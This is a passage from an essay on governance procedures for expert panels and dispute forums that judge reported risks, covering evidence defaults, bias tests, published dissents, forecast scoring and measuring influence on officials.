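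If the tests are inconclusive, letting the restriction lapse favours the developer and extending it favours caution. The organisers should choose between these before they know who will benefit. For a software bypass that adds little to existing tools, the restriction could lapse. For a suspected method of making a pathogen, the rules could allow one two-week extension with a published reason.

Rivals might also file weak reports to get a competitor's product restricted. Publishing each filer's name and the scores of their earlier reports would discourage this. Researchers who fear retaliation could give their names only to the referee.

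### How to judge a forum

Losers should accept the procedure even if they dispute the result. The clearest sign that they do is that they bring another case, or agree to defend one, without knowing who will win. If one side keeps losing and then leaves, the forum may be biased or that side may usually be wrong. Organisers can test for bias by occasionally giving the judges a case with a known answer, without telling them which case it is.

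Panels should also publish dissents, each attached to the sentence the dissenter rejects. If a panel on a disputed subject never publishes a dissent, it is probably settling its disagreements in private or choosing members who already agree. The EU's rules require its expert panel to publish opinions and the conclusions of hearings, except for trade secrets, but don't mention minority views. The panel writes its own rules of procedure, so it could add a rule for publishing them.

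Someone should later score the forecasts, which is possible only if they have dates and resolution criteria. A few results are weak evidence of a panel's accuracy. If a panel gives ten unrelated events a 90% chance each and only seven happen, a well-calibrated panel would do that badly about 7% of the time. If only 70 of 100 such events happen, bad luck is no longer a plausible explanation. This is another reason to ask many questions that resolve soon, even if the public cares more about the distant ones.

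Decisions should cite the forum's findings, and officials who reject a finding should explain why. Citations alone are weak evidence of influence, because an official can cite a finding that supports what she had already decided. Officials could measure the forum's influence by recording their intended decisions in sealed notes before it reports. After 20 cases, anyone could open the notes and count how many decisions changed. If none had, the forum would not have improved policy, though it might still have reassured the public. Observers could judge whether any changes were for the better by looking at their results.
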